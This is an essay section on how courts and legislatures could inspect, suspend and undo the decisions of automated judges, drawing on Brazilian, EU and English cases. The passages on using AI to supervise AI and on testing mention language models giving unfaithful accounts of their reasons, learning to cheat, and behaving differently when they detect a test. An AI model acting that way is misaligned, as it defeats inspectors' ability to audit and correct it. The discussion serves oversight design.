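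The committee's authority has limits. Each court makes the first assessment of its system's risk. The committee is supposed to ensure that every system is audited before use, but only "whenever possible", and auditors aren't guaranteed access to all the source code. The full council can overturn the committee's decisions. Because the council doesn't supervise the Supreme Court, the committee presumably has no power over that court's tools, MARIA and VICTOR.

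The committee also needs to know which systems exist before it can audit them. The agenda of a November 2025 meeting, in the CNJ's *Ata n. 2395889* (2025), mentions a letter that the committee had just sent to courts about mapping their AI projects, when the resolution was already eight months old. The delay is understandable, since Brazil has 91 courts and many judges had been experimenting on their own.

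### A presumption against automated judges

In *Counsel*, a magazine for barristers, Barnett and Ormerod propose a stricter starting point than the AI Act's. They want a legal presumption that courts may not use algorithms to make decisions in ordinary civil and criminal cases unless the technology has passed robust testing supervised by judges. The idea comes from *JudicialTech Supporting Justice*, a 2023 paper that Barnett wrote with four professors of law and computer science.

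The presumption rightly puts the burden of proof on a ministry that wants an automated judge, because the ministry has the money and data to test it, while a defendant who suspects a fault usually has neither. But it is unclear whether any program could overcome the presumption. Barnett and Ormerod also write that courts should resist decision-making tools "at all costs", because judgments depend so heavily on context that experienced humans should make them. If no test result could overcome the presumption, it would be a ban. Barnett and Ormerod are much more favourable to support tools, and propose one that would suggest a sentencing range and leave the sentence to the judge.

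They also argue that judges must have sole responsibility for auditing AI in criminal trials. They worry that independent computer scientists would impose their own definitions of bias. This concern is reasonable because a program can be fair by one definition and unfair by another.

Suppose a program labels defendants from two groups as high or low risk. In each group, 60% of those labeled high risk reoffend, as do 20% of those labeled low risk, so each label means the same thing in both groups.

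| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| High label | 500 | 200 |
| Would not reoffend | 600 | 720 |
| Would not reoffend but have a high label | 200 | 80 |
| Share of harmless defendants with a high label | 33% | 11% |

The program will pass an inspection that checks whether the label is equally accurate in both groups. It will fail one that checks how often harmless people are put at risk of jail, because such people in group A are three times as likely as those in the other group to get a high label. The program can't easily pass both while the groups reoffend at different rates. Choosing between the two tests is a question of justice, which computer scientists have no special authority to answer.

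Judges need not do the whole audit. Judges or a legislature could choose the definition, and statisticians could then measure whether the program meets it. Few judges know how to draw a sample or recognise test files that have leaked into a program's training data. If the judiciary owned the program and judges alone audited it, the judiciary would also be inspecting itself.

### Inspecting a court without influencing it

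Suppose a program acquits most people charged with offences at protests, and the government would prefer more convictions. A minister can't order a court to convict, but if the inspectors report to him, they could call the acquittal rate a fault and refuse to approve any new version until the rate fell. The government would then have changed the outcome of hundreds of cases without interfering in any particular one.

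Any inspector with real power over an automated judge has some power over its judgments, but an inspector without real power can only write reports, which the developer or the court can ignore.

European law tries to let regulators inspect court software without supervising the courts themselves. Article 74(8) of the AI Act assigns market surveillance of this software to data protection authorities or equally independent bodies. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 74*, their work "shall in no way affect the independence of judicial authorities" or otherwise interfere with them when they act in their judicial capacity. Article 55(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation similarly bars data protection authorities from supervising how courts process personal data in their judicial work, as does the Law Enforcement Directive in criminal cases. The AI Act therefore assigns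 the inspection of court software to some of the same authorities that these other laws keep out of judicial work.

That arrangement can work when a human judge makes the decision, because the authority can examine the software without interfering with the judge. But an automated judge acts in its judicial capacity whenever it runs, so nobody can change how it decides without affecting a judicial act. If "in no way" is taken literally, the authority could order a repair only if it altered no judgments, which would make the repair useless. If changing the software never counts as interference, the authority could make every sentence harsher and still claim to have respected the court's independence. The Act doesn't need to resolve this problem because it is written on the assumption that a human makes the final decision.

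A law on automated judges would have to choose, and it could reduce the danger by limiting how the inspectors use their power. They would be allowed to refuse a version of the program but not to write one, and to act on the program as a whole but not on a pending case. They could apply only the tests set by the legislature and would have to publish their reasons, which the court or a defendant could challenge before human judges. In the protest example, a high acquittal rate would not be a fault in itself. To show a fault, the inspectors would have to produce files in which three human judges, working separately, had all convicted and the program had acquitted.

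It also matters who the inspectors work for.

| Inspector | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Justice ministry | Money, staff and access to police and prison records | The government is a party to every public prosecution |
| Judiciary | Legal knowledge and distance from ministers | Courts may own the program, and may not want to publish its failures |
| Independent commission | Can employ both judges and statisticians | Somebody else sets its budget and appoints its members |

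The judiciary is probably the safest owner of the program. If it is the owner, an independent commission should do the inspecting, with judges deciding the commission's legal questions. The commission's budget should be fixed for several years so that a minister can't cut it after an unwelcome report. The judiciary would be an acceptable inspector if somebody else owned the program, but the ministry is the worst choice of inspector in criminal cases.

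Brazil has kept both jobs within the judiciary and given outsiders a limited role. The bar and prosecutors can read the impact assessments when there are signs of a rights violation, and can ask the committee to consider an audit. This check is useful because defence lawyers have a strong interest in finding faults, but voting members from the judiciary still decide whether to audit.

### Using AI to supervise AI

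Chesterman suggests that AI could do some of the supervision. His first method is "regulation by design", in which developers build legal limits into the software and have it record how it reaches decisions. The second, "regulation by debugging", resembles the investigation of an air crash. Engineers use the records to find out why an error happened, and then repair the system. If the owner won't repair it, a court could order the owner to do so.

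He also thinks an AI system could investigate itself. Authorities usually carry out regular checks or wait for complaints, and he proposes self-investigation as a third option. A manager accused of racial discrimination may lie about his reasons, but a system with clear instructions could examine its own conduct for bias "with a degree of candour not possible with humans".

The best argument for using programs to inspect automated judges is the amount of work a program can do. A checking program could rerun each of 100,000 decisions ten times overnight, changing the defendant's name in one run and the address in another, and report every case in which the outcome changed. A human team could never run a million comparisons, but it might have time to read the few hundred suspicious cases.

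The claim about candour is less convincing. A log can show which file a program received, what it decided and, for coded rules, which rule applied. But a language model's account of its reasons may be as unfaithful in an audit as in a judgment. Chesterman himself cites work on AI systems that learned to cheat. Using a separate program to check the first would be safer than letting the first investigate itself, but Huang and colleagues' results suggest that both may miss the same problems even if different companies built them.

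Chesterman thinks politically accountable people, not machines, should have ultimate oversight. He compares self-regulation by AI to self-regulation by industry, which can help develop good standards but needs outside limits. If the law forbids machines to perform certain functions of government, the same machines can't be responsible for enforcing the ban.

Lyria Bennett Moses was one of two scholars who responded to Chesterman in the same journal. She accepts that one tool could monitor another in court, for example by measuring over time whether a reoffending score meets a standard of fairness, but points out that somebody must first define fairness. She thinks such monitoring can reduce some worries about AI in the legal system but does not address Chesterman's deeper concern about preserving the values behind legal and political institutions.

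Ugo Pagallo is more willing to let machines decide. He borrows Hart's distinction between plain cases, where everybody agrees how the law applies, and hard cases, where they don't. Software could decide the plain cases, many of them in areas such as traffic and tax law, as long as people could ask for a human. But humans must always determine whether a case is plain or hard.

Pagallo's condition would take a lot of work to meet if a person had to classify every file, since she would have to read each one first. A legislature could do most of the classifying in advance by listing offences that are usually straightforward. The program would still have to detect when a case on the list was unusual, which is the kind of judgment that Pagallo wants to reserve for humans. As a workable compromise, the program could send a human anything that the defendant had written in her own words.

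### What testing cannot show

Even an honest, well-funded inspector will miss some faults. Suppose a fault affects one defendant in 10,000. A test on 3,000 randomly chosen files has only a 26% chance of including an affected case, yet a program that decides 100,000 cases a year would wrong about ten people annually. Inspectors can also construct test cases, but these help only if someone thinks of the unusual circumstances that trigger the fault, and nobody will think of some of them until they appear in a real defendant's case.

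Automated judges are harder to test on serious crimes. Chesterman reports that Chinese researchers had to shelve early attempts to train computers on murder cases because there were too few cases and the facts varied too much. That shortage also leaves inspectors with few cases for testing. Fare dodging produces thousands of similar files, so inspectors could have far more confidence in a program that fines passengers than in one that imposes life sentences for murder.

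Conditions also change after a test. The police may start charging a different group of people, or a new ticketing app may fail in a way that does not appear in any earlier file. Pagallo warns that even powerful AI models can give a different result after a small change in the input, which could be disastrous in a criminal trial. He wrote this in 2023, and newer models may be steadier, but an inspector would still need to check.

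Live sampling can detect such changes, though not immediately. Suppose the error rate doubles from 2% to 4% and judges re-decide 250 files a month. The inspectors would expect to find about ten errors a month instead of five. Even at the old rate, chance would produce ten or more in about one month in 30, so they might wait for another month's figures before acting. During that month, a program with 100,000 cases a year would make about 170 extra wrong decisions.

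A language model might also behave differently if something in a case file, such as an obviously invented name, reveals that the case is a test. Live sampling largely avoids this problem because inspectors choose the cases after the program has decided them.

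## Suspending a system and undoing its decisions

When inspectors find a serious fault in a program that courts are already using, somebody must be able to suspend it quickly, and somebody must correct the decisions it has already made. Suspending the program is like dismissing a bad judge. Mass reopening means reviewing or annulling all the decisions that one fault has affected, which achieves what individual appeals would if everyone appealed.

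### Who can stop the program

The court authority that runs the program can act fastest, because its staff can switch the program off. But it may not want to, since it would be blamed for the resulting backlog of cases. In Washington, officials did not fix the faulty release dates for three years after the first warning. An independent inspection commission should therefore also be able to order a stop, for perhaps 14 days, after which only human judges could extend it. If the commission does nothing, defence lawyers need a way to ask those judges for a stop. Ministers shouldn't have this power, because they could use it against a program that acquitted more protesters than they liked.

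Waiting for proof of a fault would defeat the purpose of suspension, but suspending the program on every suspicion would cause too much disruption. If inspectors stopped the program whenever a monthly sample of 250 files contained ten or more errors, twice the usual five, chance alone would lead them to suspend a sound program about once every two and a half years. Courts could tolerate that if each suspension lasted only a few days and human judges were available.

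The standard of proof for suspending a program should also depend on the penalty. The state can refund a fine with interest, so inspectors could wait for a second month's figures before stopping a program that only imposes fines. But the state can't give back time in prison, so one wrongful sentence might be enough to stop a program that jails people, if the cause is likely to recur.

A partial suspension needs less proof because it disrupts fewer cases. If the errors all involve drivers whose licences were issued abroad, the commission could send those drivers to human judges and let the program decide the rest. This works only if the inspectors know which cases the fault affects, and early in an investigation they may not.

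#### Pending cases and people in custody

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stop it. The article doesn't cover what should happen to the cases in the system afterward, so a law on automated judges would need rules for them.

| Stage of the case | A sensible rule |
|---|---|
| Waiting for a decision | A human judge decides it |
| Decided but not yet carried out | Nobody collects the fine or takes the defendant to prison until a human judge has checked the file |
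| Defendant in custody | A human judge reviews the case within days |
| Defendant acquitted or released | The decision stands, unless a prosecutor persuades a human judge that there is a specific danger |

The custody reviews should start with the shortest sentences, because someone serving two weeks might otherwise be released before a judge reviews the case. Even a faulty program usually gets most of its cases right, and some of the people it has correctly jailed will be dangerous, so reviewing each case is safer than releasing everyone at once, though slower.

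### The Dutch court that stopped SyRI

A Dutch court has shown that judges can halt a government algorithm. The algorithm, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), was meant to detect fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Officials devised it in 2014, and four local authorities used it to draw up lists of suspects, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government’s fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020).

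On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation governing SyRI breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life (The Hague District Court, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The court ordered the government to stop using the tool, according to the American Society of International Law. Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, had criticised SyRI in a brief to the court. He called the ruling one of the first in which a court anywhere had stopped such a use of technology in welfare (Scoop, *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts*, 2020).

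The case was civil and SyRI did not convict anyone, but part of the court's reasoning would also apply to an automated judge. The court objected to the legislation, so its ruling did not depend on proof that SyRI had listed a particular person by mistake. A similar challenge could succeed against a program whose errors outsiders can't see.

The ruling also came late, about six years after officials had designed SyRI. An automated judge could decide hundreds of thousands of cases in that time, so a court would need the power to suspend the program while it considered a challenge.

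Stopping SyRI was easy in one important respect, because fraud investigators could go back to finding suspects in other ways and nobody was detained while waiting for its results. When an automated judge stops, someone still has to decide its cases, and some of the defendants may be in custody.

### Finding judges to take the cases back

The courts of England and Wales have no spare capacity for this. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026), the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes with a jury, had 80,829 open cases on 30 June 2026, compared with 38,341 at the end of 2019. The magistrates' courts had another 380,230. In the three months to 30 June 2026, both received more cases than they completed.

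Long delays are already common. At the end of 2025, 21,002 Crown Court cases had been open for a year or more, according to the Law Society's *Mounting court backlogs continue to deny fair justice for all* (2026). The Law Gazette reported that one London court had offered a trial date of October 2029. In Solicitors Journal's *Court backlog figures show ongoing challenges*, the courts minister Sarah Sackman says that record investment and extra sitting days are starting to stabilise the backlog but "cannot reverse it alone".

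The magistrates' courts completed about 1.46 million cases in 2025. If software decided a quarter of them, it would handle about 7,000 a week. Suspending it for ten weeks, with no human judges free, would add 70,000 cases to the queue. A successful repair would limit the damage, because the software could then clear them overnight. If the repair failed, the queue would keep growing by 7,000 a week, and the ministry would be tempted to declare the faulty program good enough.

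The human capacity that courts need in reserve depends mostly on the type of case. If the 7,000 cases were minor ones that a magistrate could decide on paper in three minutes each, they would take 350 hours a week, or 14 magistrates working 25 hours each. At 15 minutes each, they would take 70 magistrates. A country could afford to keep that many in reserve. Contested Crown Court trials can last for days and need juries, lawyers and courtrooms, so no realistic reserve could take over a large share of them. A ministry could therefore return to human judges after automating minor cases such as fare dodging, but probably not after automating serious trials and letting its judges go.

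The reserve judges also have to stay in practice. They could do so by regularly deciding the sample of cases that inspectors use to check the program. A court authority could also switch the program off for one week a year to test whether the humans can cope. This would be inconvenient and cost money, but it could reveal problems, such as too many reserve magistrates having retired, before a real fault occurs.

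### The rail-fare convictions

Suspending the program does not help people it has already convicted. England has recently had to undo convictions in bulk twice, once through a court and once through Parliament. Human courts had made those convictions, but undoing a program's convictions would raise much the same practical problems.

The rail cases began with an error about which offences the single justice procedure covered. A 2016 order allowed train companies to use it for certain railway offences, mainly byelaw breaches. Four companies also used it to prosecute passengers under an 1889 Act for failing to produce a ticket, which the order didn't cover. The Department for Transport eventually alerted the Ministry of Justice, and the chief magistrate took six test cases. Goldspring (2024), in *Northern Trains Limited v Mark Ballington & Jade Wylie*, wrote that the same problem affected more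 than 74,000 other cases.

The train companies accepted that the prosecutions were unlawful, so the question was how to get rid of them. Magistrates can set aside their own decisions under section 142 of the Magistrates' Courts Act 1980, which exists to correct mistakes. Each case would need notice to the parties, a listing at the original court and a ruling that reopening it was in the interests of justice. The prosecutor would then drop the charge. At only ten minutes each, 74,000 cases would take about 12,300 hours, or nearly 2,500 five-hour sitting days.

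On 15 August 2024 Goldspring instead declared the six prosecutions a nullity, meaning that in law they had never happened. He thought this was also more accurate than setting the convictions aside, which would have led to acquittals even though some of the passengers "would have undoubtedly been guilty" if the companies had prosecuted them properly. A nullity left open whether the passengers had committed the offences.

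A declaration could also cover any number of cases at once. At a later hearing, Goldspring annulled 28,631 prosecutions by Northern and 41 by TransPennine Express in two minutes, according to The Railway Magazine's *Over 28,000 fare evasion prosecutions dropped*.

### The Horizon convictions

The Post Office scandal did far more harm than the rail cases, though it affected far fewer people. Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, showed money missing from branches when it wasn't, and courts convicted hundreds of the subpostmasters who ran the branches. The prosecutions were valid, unlike those in the rail cases, so no judge could declare the convictions void. The evidence was wrong, and overturning the convictions in the ordinary way would have required a separate appeal for each person.

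The UK Parliament dealt with the convictions by statute. The government introduced a bill on 13 March 2024. After the prime minister called a general election, the bill passed through both Houses on 23 May and became law the next day, according to the Post Office's *Overturned Convictions and financial redress*. The *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024* quashed every conviction it covered in England, Wales and Northern Ireland as soon as it came into force, without anyone having to apply. Scotland later passed its own Act.

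| | Rail fares | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | The chief magistrate | Parliament |
| First annulments | 15 August 2024 | 24 May 2024 |
| Number of cases | More than 74,000 with the same flaw | Hundreds of convictions |
| What was wrong | The companies had no power to prosecute this way | The software evidence was unreliable |
| Were the defendants guilty? | Some certainly were | The government called them innocent |
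| Money | Refunds of fines and costs | At least £600,000 each |

### The presumption that computers work

A rule of evidence made Horizon's faults harder to expose. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes it as a presumption that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

English law used to put the burden on the party relying on computer evidence. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, that party had to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been operating properly, and that any faults had not affected its output. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the Law Commission's advice, as Baroness Chakrabarti recalled in a House of Lords debate republished in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

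Once a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was working, according to the Expert Witness Institute's *Call for evidence use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. Showing a possible fault was hard for subpostmasters, who saw only their own screens. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that the defendants were neither IT experts nor forensic accountants, and calls the task of rebutting the presumption "unreasonably difficult".

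Reform has been slow. In January 2025 the ministry asked for evidence by April. In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to restore section 69, which JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) supported, but she withdrew it after the debate. In March Lord Beamish, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, complained in the Lords that the bill kept the "absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable (the debate is on Parallel Parliament). GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that a minister, Lord Stockwood, said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion".

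There are reasonable objections to simply bringing section 69 back. Prosecutors use digital evidence in a huge number of cases, and proving that every phone and email server worked would slow trials down. The ministry would limit any reform to evidence that software generates, including AI, and leave out material that a device merely records. It also warned that new evidence rules would not deal with a prosecutor who deliberately hides evidence, as happened in the Post Office cases, according to Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron turned the argument about volume around. If computer evidence is going to be so pervasive, she asked, "how can we allow it to remain above the law?" (Parallel Parliament)

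The presumption applies to evidence, and no court has had to decide whether it would also protect a program's verdict. If it did, a defendant convicted by an automated judge would have to find signs of a fault in a system that the state owned and she had never seen. A statute should put the burden of proof on the deployer, which has the records. Drawing on section 69, the statute might require the deployer to prove that nobody had tampered with the program, that the approved version was running, and that no known fault had affected the result.

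*Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence*, an academic response to the ministry, argues that both section 69 and the presumption are out of date because criminal justice now uses AI systems whose outputs are only probabilities. A risk score can work exactly as its developer intended and still be wrong about a third of the people it labels dangerous. Proof that such a program was "operating properly" would do little to show whether one of those people should be jailed.

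### The steps of a mass reopening

#### Preserving the records

Before anyone repairs the program, the deployer should save a copy of the faulty version, its settings, the files it received and the decisions it made. If engineers overwrite the old version while fixing the fault, nobody may be able to work out which of its decisions were wrong. When the model runs on the developer's servers, the contract has to forbid the developer from deleting old versions.

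Even a list of names can be incomplete. In February 2024 the Post Office and the Crown Prosecution Service gave the Ministry of Justice records of people who might have been convicted because of Horizon. The ministry's *Quashed convictions management information* (2025) explains that it reported 936 of them until a routine check found that it had left out eight. In Scotland, the government had to get detailed case information from other justice agencies because it doesn't run the courts day to day, according to the Scottish Government's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation*.

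#### Finding the cases

The rail cases were relatively easy to define, because the offence and the procedure together identified every unlawful prosecution. Even so, the exact number was unclear on the day of the ruling, according to the BBC's *Thousands of train fare prosecutions to be quashed*. In the Horizon cases, a caseworker had to check each person's convictions against the criteria in the Act.

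The deployer of an automated judge could run the repaired version on all the old files and list every case whose outcome changed. This could take a night instead of a year. The list would be only a starting point, because the repair might have introduced new errors and the old version might have been right in some of the listed cases. The list would also miss any wrong decision that the repaired version repeated.

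Searches tend to cover only the fault that prompted them. In the rail cases, both prosecutors told Goldspring that prosecutions brought after a passenger had unsuccessfully appealed against a penalty fare were also unlawful. He declined to rule on them because none of his six cases raised the point and a magistrates' court can't decide abstract questions of law. He was probably right, but a statute could let the judges in charge of a mass reopening order a search for related faults.

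#### Telling people

Parliament had cleared some postmasters months before anyone told them. A letter in May 2024, reprinted in Caithness Business' *Post Office Horizon System Offences Act 2024*, told postmasters to expect officials to have identified most of the convictions and sent letters by the end of July. By the end of September, caseworkers had assessed 459 of the 944 people on the list, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Quashed convictions management information* (2024). The ministry was still publishing progress figures in May 2025.

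Delays like these matter because a person who doesn't know that her conviction has been annulled may still declare it to an employer. An automated judge would at least have a recent address for most defendants. The deployer should also correct police and court records itself, so that the annulment helps people who never open the letter telling them about it.

#### Choosing annulment or review

English courts already draw a distinction that could help with this choice. Goldspring's ruling separates cases in which a court had no power to act, which are usually void, from cases in which somebody merely failed to follow a procedure. For a procedural failure, a judge asks whether Parliament intended the failure to invalidate the proceedings and, if not, whether it might have harmed either side.

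A legislature could apply the same idea to software. If an unapproved version made the decisions, or the program decided a kind of case outside its licence, the statute could void all of those decisions, as in the rail cases. A judge would then need to know only which version had run. If an approved version misread some of the evidence, most of its decisions might still be right, and human judges should review the affected cases.

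The severity of the penalty also matters. Annulling 10,000 small fines to correct 2,000 wrong ones would cost the state some money and let some fare dodgers off, but annulling 10,000 prison sentences for burglary would be much harder to justify to the victims. A legislature should also decide whether prosecutors may start again after an annulment. In principle they could, because annulment treats the original prosecution as if it never happened, so there is no acquittal to prevent a new one. But passengers who had waited years for a refund would reasonably object to a new summons.

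#### Paying compensation

In the rail cases, the companies agreed that passengers should get their fines and costs back, as they would after any successful appeal. The maximum fine was £500. In 2024, Post Office Scandal's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act becomes law* put the minimum payment for subpostmasters cleared by the Act at £600,000 each. If all 944 people on the list had qualified, the total would have been at least £566 million. The difference is understandable, since the government's letter *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024* (2024) acknowledged that some postmasters had lost their homes and livelihoods.

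A fixed scale of compensation would get money quickly to most people harmed by an automated judge's faulty decisions. They could get their fines back with interest and a set sum for each day in custody, and anyone who had lost a job or a home could claim more. The developer and the deployer should pay into a fund before the program starts work, because a small company could go bankrupt soon after a fault in the program became public.

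### Speed, finality and Parliament

Courts treat their decisions as final so that victims can stop thinking about the trial and acquitted defendants don't have to fear another one. But finality does harm when mistakes come to light slowly. Goldspring quotes a 2012 judgment which noted that Parliament had removed a short time limit on section 142 and that slips "are often not picked up immediately". Software faults are often missed at first too, and a short limit would stop courts from reopening decisions affected by the faults that took longest to find. A fair compromise would be no time limit for reopening convictions and a strict one for acquittals.

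The rail convictions could be annulled quickly because the train companies conceded almost everything. Goldspring cites an older judgment warning magistrates to be very slow to disregard their own orders as void, and to do so only when both sides and the court accept that it is inevitable. Only one of the six defendants had a lawyer at the hearing, and the rest did not appear. If a ministry denied that its program was faulty, the judges would need a proper hearing, with a publicly funded lawyer for the thousands of absent defendants.

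A statute can undo convictions much faster than contested litigation. The Horizon Act, which quashed the convictions of innocent subpostmasters, became law 72 days after it was introduced, even though the government could not yet say exactly whose convictions it would cover. But Parliament was overruling the courts, and making a habit of that is dangerous because a government could also use a statute to quash its own supporters' convictions.

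In some deference to the courts, the UK Parliament's Act left out convictions that the Court of Appeal had already considered. Oddly, this meant that a subpostmaster who had appealed and lost kept her conviction, while one who had never appealed was cleared. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support, and its review of those cases was still delayed in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

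Quashing an automated judge's decisions would insult the courts less, since no human judge would have considered the evidence. The danger of favouritism would remain, because ministers would choose which faults to address by statute. A legislature could avoid much of this danger by passing a general law before the first program starts work. The law would set the conditions for a mass reopening, and a panel of human judges would decide whether a particular fault met them. If the panel took too long, Parliament could still pass a special Act, as it did for the subpostmasters.

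## How much power the automated judge keeps under each form of control

Rehearing, approval and licensing each take away a different part of an automated judge's power. For example, a right to a human rehearing makes a program's fines easy to undo, but the program may still decide thousands of cases that nobody questions. A legislature choosing between these controls has to decide which parts of a judge's power it wants software to have.

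### Five parts of a judge's power

- Cases: a program that handles only fare dodging has less power than one that also tries burglaries.
- Discretion: a program that must impose a fixed fine has none, while one that can choose anything from a discharge to six months in prison has a great deal.
- Finality: a decision that the defendant can cancel by asking is weaker than one that only an appeal court can overturn.
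- Speed: an order that takes effect the same evening is more powerful than one that waits a month for a signature.
- Independence: a judge has less power of her own if a minister or a company can influence her decisions.

The law would protect an automated judge's independence for the sake of the defendant, not the program, so that nobody with an interest in the case could change the result.

An automated judge can have a lot of one kind of power and none of another. England's automatic online conviction would cover a few minor offences and give the software no discretion. But its convictions would take effect immediately, and the offender would have no ordinary appeal to the Crown Court.

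The table shows how much power the program has under four arrangements, from 0 (none) to 3 (about as much as a human magistrate). The program decides alone under rehearing and licensing, but needs a human judge under approval and decision support. The scores are rough estimates, and a range means the score depends on how carefully the human judge works.

| Part of power | Rehearing | Licensing | Approval | Decision support |
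|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 2 | 1 | 0–3 | 0–1 |
| Discretion | 2 | 1 | 0–2 | 0–1 |
| Finality | 1 | 2 | 0–2 | 0 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Independence | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A right to rehearing lets a legislature give the program some discretion, because a dissatisfied defendant can have a person decide instead. A licence limits the program to questions that inspectors know how to test, which rules out most questions of mercy. A licensed program's decisions are harder to undo, though inspectors may later find a fault that reopens thousands of them. Unlike a right to rehearing, a licence also stops the owner from changing the program overnight.

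The software's power varies most when a judge must approve its decisions. It has hardly any if she reads every file and forms her own view, but nearly as much as a magistrate if she signs everything. In that case it may even have power over more serious crimes than any inspector would license it to decide, because the law assumes a person is deciding them. Two courts could use the same software under the same statute and be at opposite ends of this range.

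### A stolen pack of nappies

Suppose a woman takes a £12 pack of nappies from a supermarket and pleads guilty on an online form. The usual fine is £120. She once received a police caution, a formal warning rather than a conviction. Since a recent update, the software counts cautions as convictions, so it doubles her fine to £240. She also writes on the form that her benefits were two weeks late.

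Under rehearing, the program fines her £240 the same evening. If she asks for a human judge, a magistrate who reads about the late benefits might give her a discharge. If she pays to get it over with, the update costs her £120 and nobody learns that it is faulty.

Under licensing, the result depends on what the licence covers. If the licence requires a human judge for every case with a written statement, the program never decides hers. If she had left the statement box empty, she would have paid £240 unless the inspectors had already caught the fault by comparing the program's new version with the old one. If they found the fault later, they could have everyone's money returned, including hers.

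Under approval, a magistrate sees a draft order for £240 the next morning and has three minutes to review it. She may well notice the line about benefits and reduce the fine. She is much less likely to notice the caution miscounted as a conviction, since £240 looks like a normal fine for someone with a previous conviction.

Under decision support, the software suggests a fine of around £240, and a magistrate then decides the case herself. She can ignore the suggestion, but it may still lead her to set a higher fine than she would have chosen without it.

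Someone has to read this woman's form to notice the late benefits. An inspection of the program is more likely to reveal the miscounted caution, which affects everybody with a similar record. A court that wanted to deal with both problems would need people to give some attention to individual cases as well as inspect the program.

### Volokh's promotion

Volokh would make a program a judge once it passed his persuasion test, which compares the program with the people it would replace, not with an ideal judge. The test is named after John Henry, the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill.

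1. The organisers enter the program in a contest with, say, ten average judges.
2. Each contestant writes opinions in perhaps ten cases.
3. A panel of experts reads the opinions without knowing which ones came from the program.
4. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do.

The standard is higher for more senior courts. A candidate for a supreme court would have to match experienced appeal judges, while a candidate for a traffic court would only have to match the people who decide cases there now.

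Volokh would start the program as an assistant that drafts opinions. If judges almost never had to revise its drafts and it passed the test, he would promote it, as a law firm promotes an associate to partner and stops checking every document she writes. He prefers promotion to permanent supervision partly because a judge who reviews drafts can put her own prejudices back in, such as favour for a lawyer who donated to her election campaign.

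He would not spring this on the public. He thinks the US Constitution assumes that federal judges are human, since it mentions their oaths and salaries, and that automated judges would therefore need a constitutional amendment. Businesses could try the software first by agreeing to let it arbitrate their disputes. That stage has begun. The law professor Eric Posner discussed several AI arbitration platforms in an April 2026 lecture, including one from the American Arbitration Association, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

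Volokh's comparison with average judges is fair, and critics of automation often forget to make it. But judges who rarely revise a program's drafts may have stopped reading them, so the program might look most ready for promotion in the courts that checked it least. Ten cases are also far too few, because a program that errs in 10% of cases has a 35% chance of getting through ten without a mistake.

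Volokh's AI judge would write the most persuasive argument it could for each possible result and then choose the result with the best argument. If it had learned from judgments that mostly upheld convictions, it might favor conviction simply because it was better at arguing for it. The parties might also persuade a program too easily. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI advocates of differing ability argue before 20 model set-ups acting as judges. If better advocacy sways a program more than it sways a human judge, promoting the program will help whichever side can afford better software.

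Volokh treats disputes about facts separately, because a persuasive opinion can still be wrong about the facts. He would show the contestants recorded testimony from cases in which the organisers know the truth, perhaps because decisive evidence turned up later. This is a sound test, but it needs enough such cases.

### Kleinberg's bail program

The best-known numbers in favour of giving software more power come from a study of New York bail decisions by Kleinberg and colleagues. Their data covered 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013, and they tested the trained program on more than 100,000 other cases. Winter (2022) reports in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* that, in simulations, the program could have cut missed court dates and rearrests by at least 14.4% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by at least 18.5%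 without any increase in crime. It could also have reduced crime and racial disparities at the same time, and a national dataset gave similar results.

But nobody can observe what the jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them, and a program that does well on old records may do worse in a real court.

Some of the simulated improvement may come from consistency rather than special insight. Kleinberg and colleagues also built a model that predicted the judges' own decisions, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that it reduced crime more than the judges did. It had learned the judges' habits but applied them more evenly.

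If a court adopted the program, the program would take over from judges the job of predicting who was likely to miss court or offend again. Somebody else would have to choose between jailing fewer people and preventing more crime, a choice that judges now make case by case, usually without saying so. Winter thinks legislatures should make it openly, with the program showing them the likely effects of each option. He calls this "transparency of options" and suspects that it matters more to a democracy than being able to read a judge's reasons in a single case. Judges would lose a great deal of discretion under this plan, but the program would take over only the predictions.

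A legislature might still want to keep judges for some defendants. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) suggests that individual judgement is most valuable when important information, including morally important information, is missing from the algorithm's training data. The law could require a fixed rule in most bail cases but name in advance the types of case in which a judge may weigh everything, such as those where the defendant is the only carer of a small child.

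### Language models as judges

Bail programs only make predictions, so they show little about how software would use wider discretion. Several recent experiments have put language models in a judge's position and compared them with people.

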